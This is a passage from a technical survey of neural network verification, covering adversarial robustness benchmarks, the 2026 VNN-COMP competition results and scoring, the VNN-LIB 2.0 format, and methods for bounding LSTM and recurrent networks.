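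### Small changes of pixels and real failures

Few systems fail because somebody has adjusted every pixel by a few brightness levels. Critics therefore doubt that success on this test predicts much about failures in ordinary use. For example, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones.

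Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. The RobustBench paper reports that adversarial training helps on average over the whole set of common corruptions, which includes noise and blur. One adversarially trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 82.82% on this set, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network, though it also had extra training data. Methods aimed directly at corruptions reach 92.78%. On ImageNet, the only L∞-trained network in the corruption ranking scores 36.09%, lower than an ordinary ResNet-50 at 39.48%.

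In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no benefit on naturally different pictures, such as newly collected photographs. Defended models can also lose much of their added robustness under a different kind of attack. *Auto-ART* describes a comparison of 16 defended models under nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing.

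Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers classify pictures as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently labelled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers' labels matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because each choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers. Results from 17 other robust models, not used to make the pictures, are better evidence. Their labels matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

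Another complaint is that 8/255 is too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a simple detector can recognise almost all of AutoAttack's pictures, so these attacks would rarely succeed against a system that had one. But an attacker who knows about the detector could try to fool it too, and the history of broken defences suggests this often works.

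There are good reasons to keep the small-norm test, although it doesn't replace testing a classifier in fog. Security depends on the worst change an attacker can find, which an average over fog and blur doesn't measure. Croce and colleagues also point to uses outside security, such as networks that adapt better to new tasks or are easier to interpret. A perturbation ball is also easy to specify exactly, unlike "any foggy street".

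## The VNN-COMP competition: what current tools verify, and on which networks

No verifier can handle the networks at the top of RobustBench. The best evidence of what verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers test the leading tools on the same problems. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, describe the first edition, in 2020, as a friendly competition without a winner. The teams used their own computers, with 4 to 40 processors, so their running times were not comparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented machines of about equal cost.

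### Rules and scoring

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The network is an ONNX file, a common format that stores a trained network as a graph of operations. The specification is a VNN-LIB file, which describes the violation the tool should look for. For local robustness, the file gives lower and upper limits for every pixel and adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the correct one.

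A benchmark is a group of related instances, usually with a combined time limit of no more than six hours. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for each wrong one. Timeouts and "unknown" earn nothing. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the results, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

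Penalties for wrong answers can outweigh hundreds of correct ones. In 2026 the tool NeuralSAT solved 963 instances of safeNLP, a text benchmark, and got 86 wrong. It earned 9,630 points and lost 12,900, so it scored zero on the benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89 there and finished third overall instead of fourth.

Usually nobody knows in advance whether a network satisfies the property being tested. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. In 2021 they still settled disagreements by majority vote.

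The participants also vote on the benchmarks. A proposal goes into the regular track if at least half of them support it, and into the extended track if at least one does. In 2026 every proposal got at least one vote. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. Teams can also choose their tool's settings for each benchmark. The results therefore show what a tool can do with its developers' help, and someone who applies it to a new problem may get worse results.

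### Results in 2026

According to Ladner and colleagues, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks, 24 of which were in the regular track. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also won in 2021, 2022 and 2025.

Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 solved instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new". Vibecheck got the top score, sometimes tied, on 15 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks and gave no wrong answers in that track. A beginner might not have managed this, since Bak had already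 developed an established verifier, nnenum, although nnenum finished eleventh.

The overall share of solved instances, 94% for α,β-CROWN, depends heavily on safeNLP. It supplies almost a third of the regular track, and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters. The results for single benchmarks are more informative. The table gives those of α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
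|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Fully connected | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual CNN | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | CNN with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

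The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on the largest networks in the table but failed to solve more than a third of those on the tiny transformers. The percentages in the table are not certified accuracies. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, the proposers had removed pictures that a simple bound could certify, so the remaining instances are harder than average.

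VGG-16, a well-known convolutional classifier for ImageNet, is the most impressive benchmark by size. Some of its 18 specifications let a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 colour values change. α,β-CROWN proved in all 18 chosen cases that no permitted change makes the network misclassify the photograph. Fifteen of the proofs took less than half a minute each, and the other three took 17 to 19 minutes each.

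Eighteen cases are far too few to estimate certified accuracy, though. Ladner and colleagues also do not give the size of the permitted changes, so we cannot compare the proofs with the 4/255 limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet. If only a few pixels can vary, most neurons' values barely change, which keeps the bounds tight even in a huge network.

The certified-training benchmark was harder, although its CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks were much smaller. α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 instances unsolved. Kaulen had deliberately included 18 that the same tool had already failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

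### How many benchmarks use each architecture

Ladner and colleagues list the network types for 25 of the 30 benchmarks. Sixteen of these include convolutional layers, and three of those also include vision transformers. The other nine use networks without convolutions, mostly fully connected ones. None of the 25 includes recurrent networks.

One of the five missing benchmarks, on certified training, consists of convolutional networks. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of the other four. Two of these have "ACAS Xu" in their names, so they presumably use the fully connected ACAS Xu networks. The other two, one on adaptive cruise control and one called "smart turn multimodal", could each contain a recurrent network.

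Convolutional networks dominate less if we count instances. Of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, 1,811 belong to benchmarks without convolutions. More than half of those come from safeNLP, so this majority is weak evidence of where researchers put their effort. But it confirms that the competition is about feed-forward networks in general.

Earlier benchmarks also seem to lack recurrent networks. Brix and colleagues group the benchmarks of 2020 to 2022 by type, and none of the groups is recurrent. Fourteen of the 2026 benchmarks have 2023 or 2024 in their names, and none of these is recurrent, although the organisers may have since dropped others from those years.

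*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists a reinforcement learning benchmark, "RL Benchmarks", made up of fully connected ReLU networks with 128 to 512 neurons and four to eight inputs. Like the ACAS Xu networks, these are small feed-forward policies.

In the 2026 vote, a proposed benchmark needed only one supporter and no proposal failed, so the vote does not explain why recurrent networks were missing that year. A complete lack of tools does not explain it either, since the developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, which finished first, third and fifth, all list recurrent networks among the architectures their tools support. Without a benchmark, nobody has compared how well the tools handle them. The scoring also gives specialists little reason to enter, because a tool that handled only recurrent networks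 could earn at most 100 points, from a benchmark that someone would first have to propose.

### Sequences and control problems as feed-forward networks

Several benchmarks involve sequences or control, but their proposers have turned the problem into a single pass through a feed-forward network. Collins Aerospace, for example, supplied three convolutional networks that predict how long an aircraft component, such as an engine, will last. Each takes a fixed window of sensor readings over time, 400 to 800 numbers in total, whereas a recurrent network could process the readings one by one.

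The specifications for these networks cover more than robustness. Some limit how much the prediction can change when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the prediction to move in the right direction when readings shift, or to stay within an expected range. Seven tools solved all 62 instances. Each proof applies to one window, and these networks retain nothing from before it, so the tools don't have to handle a growing hidden state.

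In the safeNLP benchmark, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks only a small classifier that takes this list as input, so it doesn't have to handle a sequence. In one of the two tasks, the classifier detects when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The proposers rewrote each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

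A new rewording could still fall outside the box. Conversely, a counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found do not show that 662 rewordings fool the classifier.

Bitrate policies choose the quality of the next piece of a streamed video. The NN4Sys benchmark includes five of these policies, each as a single network. Its specifications limit the prediction error or require monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must lead to a larger output. The specifications cover single decisions rather than a whole viewing session.

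The benchmark cersyve comes closest to verifying a closed loop. It contains safety certificates, which are networks that mark out a set of safe states for a controlled system. The tool has to prove that every state in the set meets the safety constraints and that one step of the system never leads out of the set. Together, these show that a system starting in the set stays safe for any number of steps. To express the proof in terms of a single network pass, the proposers put the certificate, the policy, the constraints and the equations of motion into one network file.

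These systems are small, with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The even split may arise because each control task has two certificates, one from initial training and one that was then fine-tuned.

LSNC-ReLU applies a related idea to the stability of a simulated quadrotor. It replaces the physics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it, so that the tools do not have to handle sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. Their proofs are about the imitation, so they apply to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the network's error.

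### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Proposers pack so much into a single network partly because the old file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, allows only one network with one input and one output. LinearizeNN, a benchmark about an aircraft taxiing controller, needed a condition that relates the output to the input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output.

Monotonicity causes a similar problem because it compares two runs of the same network. Suppose f has a single output. Then f is monotonic if

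f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′.

A violation of monotonicity consists of two inputs with x ≤ x′ and f(x) > f(x′). To check for one with the old format, users first had to merge two copies of f into a larger network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a tool then cannot reuse one copy's bounds for the other, and that the merged file is not the one people deploy.

Roy and colleagues' new version of the specification language lets a specification declare several networks. It can mark two of them as equal, meaning that one network is applied twice, or as having the same structure but different weights, for example before and after retraining. Specifications can also refer to several inputs and outputs or to values inside the network, and can multiply variables. Under version 1.0, developers had to write their own file readers, which did not all accept the same files.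 The new version has an exact grammar and meaning, which Roy and colleagues checked with the proof assistant Agda.

All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both versions, and four extended benchmarks came only in the new version. On "monotonic ACAS Xu", four tools found a violation in all 50 instances. On "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which uses pairs of networks with the same structure, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted four. Comparisons of networks were rare in the literature Leofante and colleagues surveyed in 2018, so a competition benchmark for them is a clear advance.

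In principle, the new format can also describe a recurrent network or a control loop over a few steps. For a recurrent network f with hidden state h, three steps would be

h₁ = f(h₀, x₁), h₂ = f(h₁, x₂), h₃ = f(h₂, x₃),

with three declared copies of f and equations that pass each hidden state to the next copy. This is unrolling again, however, so the problem still grows with the number of steps. The format makes such a specification easier to write and lets tools exploit the fact that the copies are identical, but nobody has yet shown in the competition how much that helps.

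### Wrong answers and unproved "proofs"

The organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers in the regular track in 2026, including reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 of them, many because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and α,β-CROWN one.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers can run the network on a counterexample, but a tool that reports a proof supplies nothing they can check. Its answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a violation.

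The VNN-COMP score does not distinguish proofs from correct guesses. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer says these answers are unsound. Its guesses were mostly right, and it got credit for 204 proofs, including 115 on ACAS Xu, with only two penalties.

On the transformer benchmark, ACT got credit for proving all 200 instances, typically in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Ladner and colleagues do not explain this result. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The competition would probably not have caught a bug, because the benchmark's proposers had removed almost all pictures on which an attack succeeded. The proposers themselves warn that this version may fail to reveal unsound tools.

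Two benchmarks test for such mistakes. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Of its 100 formulas, 50 are known to have a solution and 50 are known to have none. SoundnessBench, which α,β-CROWN's developers proposed, contains 60 artificial instances, some with counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on this benchmark. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it, and Vibecheck gave none. In the long run, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

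### Rounding errors

Even checking a counterexample is tricky because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so they accepted some inputs that did not strictly violate the property. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" to it.

Since 2026, an input submitted as a violation has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the same software, because very close cases can still depend on the version. Suppose the correct class scores 2.00000 and another class scores 1.99995. A tool that submits this input as a violation still gets its 10 points, since the scores are within 0.0001 of a tie, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

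Rounding is a deeper problem for the proofs, because many of them assume exact arithmetic. Take the function

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, for x between 0 and 1.

In exact arithmetic, y equals x. In the 32-bit arithmetic that deployed programs usually use, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding x changes nothing and y is always 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is, but the program would violate this every time. Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but much smaller rounding errors can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

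VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this choice explicit. A specification can name the number format the network uses, such as 32-bit, or declare its variables as "real". The second option lets the tool reason about exact numbers, with the understanding that the result may not hold for the running program. Roy and colleagues included it to avoid excluding the many existing tools that work this way. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU, for which they make no such claim.

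## LSTM classifiers: carrying bounds through a recurrent network

VNN-COMP seems never to have included recurrent networks, so the evidence on verifying them comes from tests that each method's developers chose. Most of these methods carry linear bounds through the network, as verifiers do for CIFAR-10 classifiers. In a recurrent network, the bounds have to pass through the same layer many times, and in an LSTM they also have to pass through products of two uncertain values.

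### The recurrent step and the LSTM cell

With tanh as its activation function, the step of a plain recurrent network is

hₜ = tanh(A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ + b).

The tanh function is S-shaped and has values between −1 and 1. After the last step, an output layer turns the hidden state into one score per class.

An LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", has a second memory called the cell state, c, and three gates that control what enters and leaves it. The gates use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has values between 0 and 1. One step computes

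forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)

input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)

output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)

candidate: gₜ = tanh(W_g [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_g)

cell state: cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hidden state: hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ).

The square brackets join two lists into one, and the dots multiply lists entry by entry. If an entry of the forget gate is 0.9 and the matching entry of the input gate is 0.1, the cell keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the candidate. If the gate entries are 1 and 0 instead, the cell keeps its old value unchanged, which lets an LSTM carry information over many steps.

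### Why bounds loosen over time

After unrolling the network, a verifier can substitute backwards from the last step to the first. A new input enters at every step, so the final limit on the margin between two classes contains a term for each of them:

margin ≥ k + Σₜ (aₜ · xₜ − ε‖aₜ‖₁).

Here xₜ is the original input at step t, the lists aₜ and the constant k come from the substitution, and ‖aₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in aₜ. The formula allows every number in the sequence to change by up to ε.

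Errors still accumulate when the network is unrolled. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, both between −1 and 1, so that its possible values form a square, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. Interval bounds enclose the rotated square in a larger upright one at every step, which multiplies the limits by √2. After ten steps, the bounds allow values between −32 and 32. But rotation doesn't change the distance from the centre, so the true coordinates stay between −√2 and √2, or about −1.41 and 1.41.

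Linear bounds solve this particular problem. Backward substitution combines the ten rotations into one rotation by 450 degrees, which is the same as a quarter turn, and gives the exact limits of −1 and 1.

The activation functions still cause errors, because straight lines enclose a curve only approximately. Suppose the lines add an error of 0.01 at each step and the recurrent weights multiply all earlier errors by 1.2. The total error is about 0.05 after 4 steps and 0.59 after 14. With a factor of 0.8, the total would never exceed 0.05. In real networks, the error can grow faster than in this example, because wider ranges also make the lines fit less well.

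Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a plain recurrent network that predicts the levels in a system of tanks. They compared the bound with the largest value they could find by sampling and active search. The gap was about 1% for short sequences and about 30% for long ones. Some of the 30% may come from the search missing the worst case rather than from a loose bound. They had trained the network to be stable. In an unstable network, the effect of a disturbance can keep growing, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all sequence lengths.

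For classifiers, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, found a larger gap. Their verifier, also called POPQORN, searches for the largest ε at which its bounds still prove the classification. They tested it on networks that read MNIST digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, called frames. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, the average L∞ distances were:

| Frames | Certified by POPQORN | Found by an attack | Ratio |
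|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true limit for each picture lies between the two distances. From 4 to 14 frames, the certified distance halves but the attack needs a larger change, so the longer networks do not seem less robust. Looser bounds are the more likely reason for the smaller certified distance, unless the attack also becomes weaker with more steps.

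### Why gates are harder than ReLUs

A ReLU or a tanh has one input, so a verifier can enclose its graph between two lines. The product σ(x) · tanh(y) has two inputs, and its graph is a curved surface that a verifier has to enclose between two planes.

Suppose both x and y lie between −1 and 1. The product then ranges from −0.557 to 0.557. Two tilted planes describe it better than these two constants:

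0.381y − 0.182 ≤ σ(x) · tanh(y) ≤ 0.381y + 0.182.

The planes are 0.364 apart, compared with 1.114 for the constants. No valid pair of planes can be much closer, because any upper plane must be at least 0.176 high at the centre of the square to stay above the surface at two opposite corners. The function tanh(y) alone stays within 0.082 of the line 0.762y. As a share of each function's highest value, the error is about 33% for the product and 11% for tanh.

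Finding the planes is also harder than finding the usual lines for a ReLU, which a formula gives directly from the ReLU's range. According to Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, no such formula exists for the best planes around an LSTM's products, so a verifier has to search for them. An LSTM layer with 32 hidden units that reads 14 frames contains 3 × 32 × 14 = 1,344 products, and each needs an upper and a lower plane.

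### Four ways to choose the planes

POPQORN searches for each plane by gradient descent. This made it the first verifier to give guaranteed bounds for LSTMs, but it needed a lot of computation. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 inputs took about 4 hours with 4 frames and a day with 14 frames. Ryou and colleagues also object that the search is not guaranteed to find the best planes.

Tianyu Du and colleagues published Cert-RNN in 2021. According to *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Cert-RNN uses tangents to fit the S-shaped functions more closely and treats the products case by case. It produced tighter bounds than POPQORN.

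Ryou and colleagues turned the search into a linear program, a problem that standard software solves quickly. Their verifier, Prover, finds an upper plane as follows:

1. Compute the ranges of x and y by backward substitution.
2. Sample points from the rectangle these ranges form.
3. Find the plane that lies on or above the surface at every sampled point with the smallest total gap.
4. Find where the surface rises furthest above the plane between the sampled points, and raise the plane by that amount.

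With only the four corners as samples, the linear program can return 0.381y + 0.176 for the example above. Near x = 1 and y = 0.85, the surface rises just over 0.005 above this plane. Raising the plane by 0.006 gives the valid upper bound 0.381y + 0.182. More samples bring the result closer to the best possible plane.

The plane that fits one product best may be a poor choice for the final margin, so Prover can compute several valid planes for each product and mix them. Any weighted average of valid upper planes is also valid, so gradient descent can adjust the weights for each input without making the proof unsound.

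DeepPrism, the verifier that Lin and colleagues built, also uses linear programs but measures the planes differently. It looks at the volume between the upper and the lower plane, which equals the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre. In the example this is 4 × 0.364, or about 1.46. DeepPrism minimises

0.674 · (distance at the centre) + 0.326 · (tilt),

where the tilt adds up how far the height of each plane at its corners differs from its height at the centre.

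Lin and colleagues' method probably improves on Prover because it penalises tilt. They attribute the improvement to choosing both planes together, but their formula doesn't support this explanation. The distance at the centre is the upper plane's height minus the lower plane's, and the tilt is a sum of one part for each plane. The two planes share no constraint, so optimising them separately would give the same result. Lin and colleagues also note that with many samples, Prover's total gap measures nearly the same thing as the distance at the centre, so using that distance is unlikely to explain the improvement. Backward substitution multiplies earlier errors by the slopes of the planes, so flatter planes may pass on less error from one step to the next.

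### Results on digits, speech and text

Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with Prover and RNN-Guard, a 2023 method, on 100 inputs per setting, leaving out inputs that the network misclassified. The table gives the number of verified inputs on MNIST at ε = 0.012 when each product gets one pair of planes. Running times, apparently in seconds per input, ranged from 1.8 to 6.2 for DeepPrism, from 1.5 to 5.5 for Prover, and from 5.8 to 22.8 for RNN-Guard.

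| Network | Frames | DeepPrism | Prover | RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 32 units | 4 | 83 | 45 | 40 |
| 2 layers of 32 units | 4 | 68 | 49 | 25 |
| 3 layers of 32 units | 4 | 59 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 layer of 64 units | 4 | 88 | 81 | 53 |
| 1 layer of 128 units | 4 | 93 | 86 | 62 |
| 1 layer of 32 units | 7 | 53 | 14 | 7 |

All three verifiers do much worse with seven frames than with four. Wider networks are easier to verify, perhaps because they classify with larger margins. The networks are tiny compared with those in image verification. If each of four frames contains a quarter of the picture, the first LSTM in the table has about 29,000 parameters and the one with 128 units has about 167,000.

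Mixing several planes helps, but the length of the sequence still matters. With the finest division that Lin and colleagues tried, which cuts each rectangle into 16 parts, DeepPrism gave these results for the one-layer networks with 32 units:

| ε | 4 frames: verified | 7 frames: verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 89 | 71 |
| 0.014 | 72 | 32 |
| 0.017 | 38 | 10 |
| 0.020 | 23 | 3 |

The runs took about 25 seconds with four frames and 45 with seven. Some of the other published times are unreliable. All six times for the two-layer network with a 16-part division are identical to those for the 128-unit network with a 4-part division, which looks like a copying error.

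Lin and colleagues find little difference between DeepPrism and Prover when both tools mix planes. The new way of choosing planes therefore matters most when there is no time for the slower refinement.

Speech is a more natural use of an LSTM. Ryou and colleagues were the first to verify speech classifiers. They let the attacker change the sound recording itself, so their verifier must also carry bounds through the steps that prepare the signal. Cutting the recording into frames and applying a Fourier transform are linear operations, but computing the energy at each frequency requires squares and the next stage takes logarithms, and each of these needs its own relaxation.

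The change to a recording is measured in decibels relative to its loudest sample. At −80 dB, each sample may change by at most a ten-thousandth of the loudest one, and at −100 dB by at most a hundred-thousandth. On Google Speech Commands, a collection of short spoken words in 35 classes, DeepPrism with the 16-part division verified 67 of 100 inputs at −100 dB, 30 at −90 dB and 6 at −80 dB. The runs took about 460 to 680 seconds. On recordings of spoken digits, which have only ten classes, DeepPrism verified 85 at −80 dB.

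These changes are very small. A 16-bit recording has 32,768 steps between silence and its maximum. If the loudest sample is at the maximum, a change of −100 dB is about a third of one step, and −80 dB is about three steps. The proofs are a technical advance, but on the larger vocabulary they cover only changes little larger than the recording's rounding error.

Lin and colleagues tested a text classifier that decides whether a film review is positive. The number of verified inputs fell from 95 at ε = 0.05 to 54 at 0.11 and 4 at 0.15. As with smoothing, the proofs cover small changes to the word vectors but may not cover replacing one word with another.

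POPQORN can also compute a separate limit for each word while holding the others fixed. In one question that the network correctly classified as asking about a place, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest limits. For pen strokes, the method usually gave smaller limits for early points than for late ones. Each point records a movement from the previous one, so an early change shifts the rest of the digit. A verifier can therefore show which parts of a sequence matter most, even when its limits are far from tight.

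### Splitting neurons in a recurrent network

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, adapted branch and bound to recurrent networks. They start with bounds like those of POPQORN and split a few neurons if the proof fails.

In a recurrent network, the effect of a split depends on the time step as well as the neuron. A split at the first step can tighten the bounds at every later step, while a split at the last step affects only the output. Each split also creates two cases, and the verifier must recompute all later steps for both. Lin and Hong use SHAP, a method for estimating how much each neuron contributes to the output, to choose up to five promising neurons, which they then split in order of time.

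They illustrate this with made-up numbers for a two-step network. The correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting one neuron at the first step creates two cases. In one, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19. In the other, these limits are 0.27 and 0.17. The proof succeeds in both cases without a split at the second step.

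Unlike ReLUs, tanh and sigmoid remain curved after a split, so for LSTMs Lin and Hong choose the splitting point that leaves the smallest area between the bounding lines. In the earlier example, σ(x) · tanh(y) stayed within 0.182 of a plane. Splitting the range of x at 0 reduces this distance to 0.114 on each side.

The experiments used the first 50 inputs of each collection and allowed an L2 change of up to ε at every step. Starting at 0.005, Lin and Hong raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the bounds alone failed, and then tried splitting at that ε. For small LSTMs on MNIST, this recovered the following numbers of inputs:

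| Frames | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The second number in each cell is the number of inputs for which the bounds failed before ε reached 0.1. Over all four widths, splitting recovered 64% of these inputs with two frames but only 21% with seven. Each new frame adds relaxed gates, so a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error.

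Plain recurrent networks followed the same pattern. Lin and Hong reshaped CIFAR-10 pictures into sequences of 8 to 32 steps. For a ReLU network with 32 hidden units, splitting recovered 33 of 47 pictures with 8 steps and 17 of 50 with 32 steps. On pen strokes with 45 steps, it recovered 11 of 50. Splitting always took longer than the bounds alone, especially for tanh, because the verifier has to fit new lines in every case.

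These numbers represent less progress than it might seem, because an input counts as recovered if splitting raised its certified ε by even one step of 0.001. The tables do not include how much further the certified ε could rise, so their figures are not certified accuracies.

Many of the sequences in these experiments are also images split into steps. A digit in four frames or a CIFAR-10 picture in eight steps has no natural order in time, and people would normally classify it with a convolutional network. These tests help measure how error grows with the number of steps, because the content stays the same, but they are weak evidence that the tools could handle an hour of sensor readings.

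### Sequences of any length

Unrolling needs a maximum length. To prove something about sequences of any length, a verifier can use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Take

h₀ = 0, hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with every xₜ between 0 and 1.

To prove that h never exceeds 2, we need only two checks. First, the starting value, 0, is below 2. Second, if hₜ₋₁ is at most 2, then hₜ is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The second check covers one pass through one layer, so a tool for feed-forward networks can do it, and the work does not grow with the length of the sequence.

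*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) presents a way to find such conditions automatically. The method reduces a recurrent problem to simpler problems without recurrence, and the prototype was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. Ryou and colleagues point out that the method handles only plain recurrent networks, not LSTMs.

Finding a useful invariant can be hard even in simple cases. For the rotating hidden state, a search restricted to upright boxes would fail, because one step moves the corners of any such box outside it. A regular octagon works because a 45-degree rotation maps it onto itself. The smallest one that has upright sides and contains the starting square proves that no coordinate ever exceeds √2.

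Every hidden value in an LSTM stays between −1 and 1, because it is the product of a sigmoid and a tanh. If the cell state starts at 0, its absolute value cannot exceed t after t steps, because each step adds at most 1. These invariants hold for every LSTM and every input, so they do not help prove that a particular input keeps its class.

An invariant can also include many hidden states that the network never reaches, and the proof may then fail because of one of them. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for policies with memory. Its method, RNN-ProVe, runs the policy to collect hidden states and trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones. It then estimates how often unwanted behaviour occurs among the feasible states, with a statistical limit on the error. The result depends on the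 classifier's accuracy and on whether the collected histories cover those that matter, so it is weaker than a proof for all histories.

Another option is to extract a finite automaton from the network. An automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them after each input symbol. Suppose a network reads strings of the letters a and b and should reject every string that contains two b's in a row. An automaton needs three states to do this: the last letter was not b, the last letter was b, and two b's in a row have appeared. A program can check such an automaton for strings of any length by following the transitions between its states.

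A proof about the automaton applies to the network only if the two agree on every string. Ryou and colleagues mention a method that learns the automaton by querying the network, but it checks agreement statistically and so can't guarantee it. Counterexamples are more reliable because anyone can check one by running the original network on the string.

### Undecidability and finite precision

Bollig proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a recurrent classifier with unlimited precision gives any string a score of at least 1/2. For a spam filter, this would mean asking whether any possible email counts as spam. The proof covers classifiers with a ReLU hidden layer and a sigmoid output that read strings over a finite alphabet.

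The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move between states at random. Whether such an automaton accepts some string with at least a given probability θ is known to be undecidable. Bollig turns the automaton into a network as follows:

1. Each hidden value stores the probability of being in one state.
2. He arranges the states so that only one letter leads into each of them. All the transition probabilities then fit into one weight matrix.
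3. When the network reads a letter, it subtracts 1 from the value of every state that the letter does not lead into. Probabilities are at most 1, so the ReLU sets these values to 0, and the others get the correct new probabilities.
4. The output layer adds the probabilities of the accepting states, subtracts θ and applies the sigmoid. The score is at least 1/2 exactly when the automaton accepts with a probability of at least θ.

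An algorithm that could answer the question for every network could therefore also answer it for every probabilistic automaton, which is impossible.

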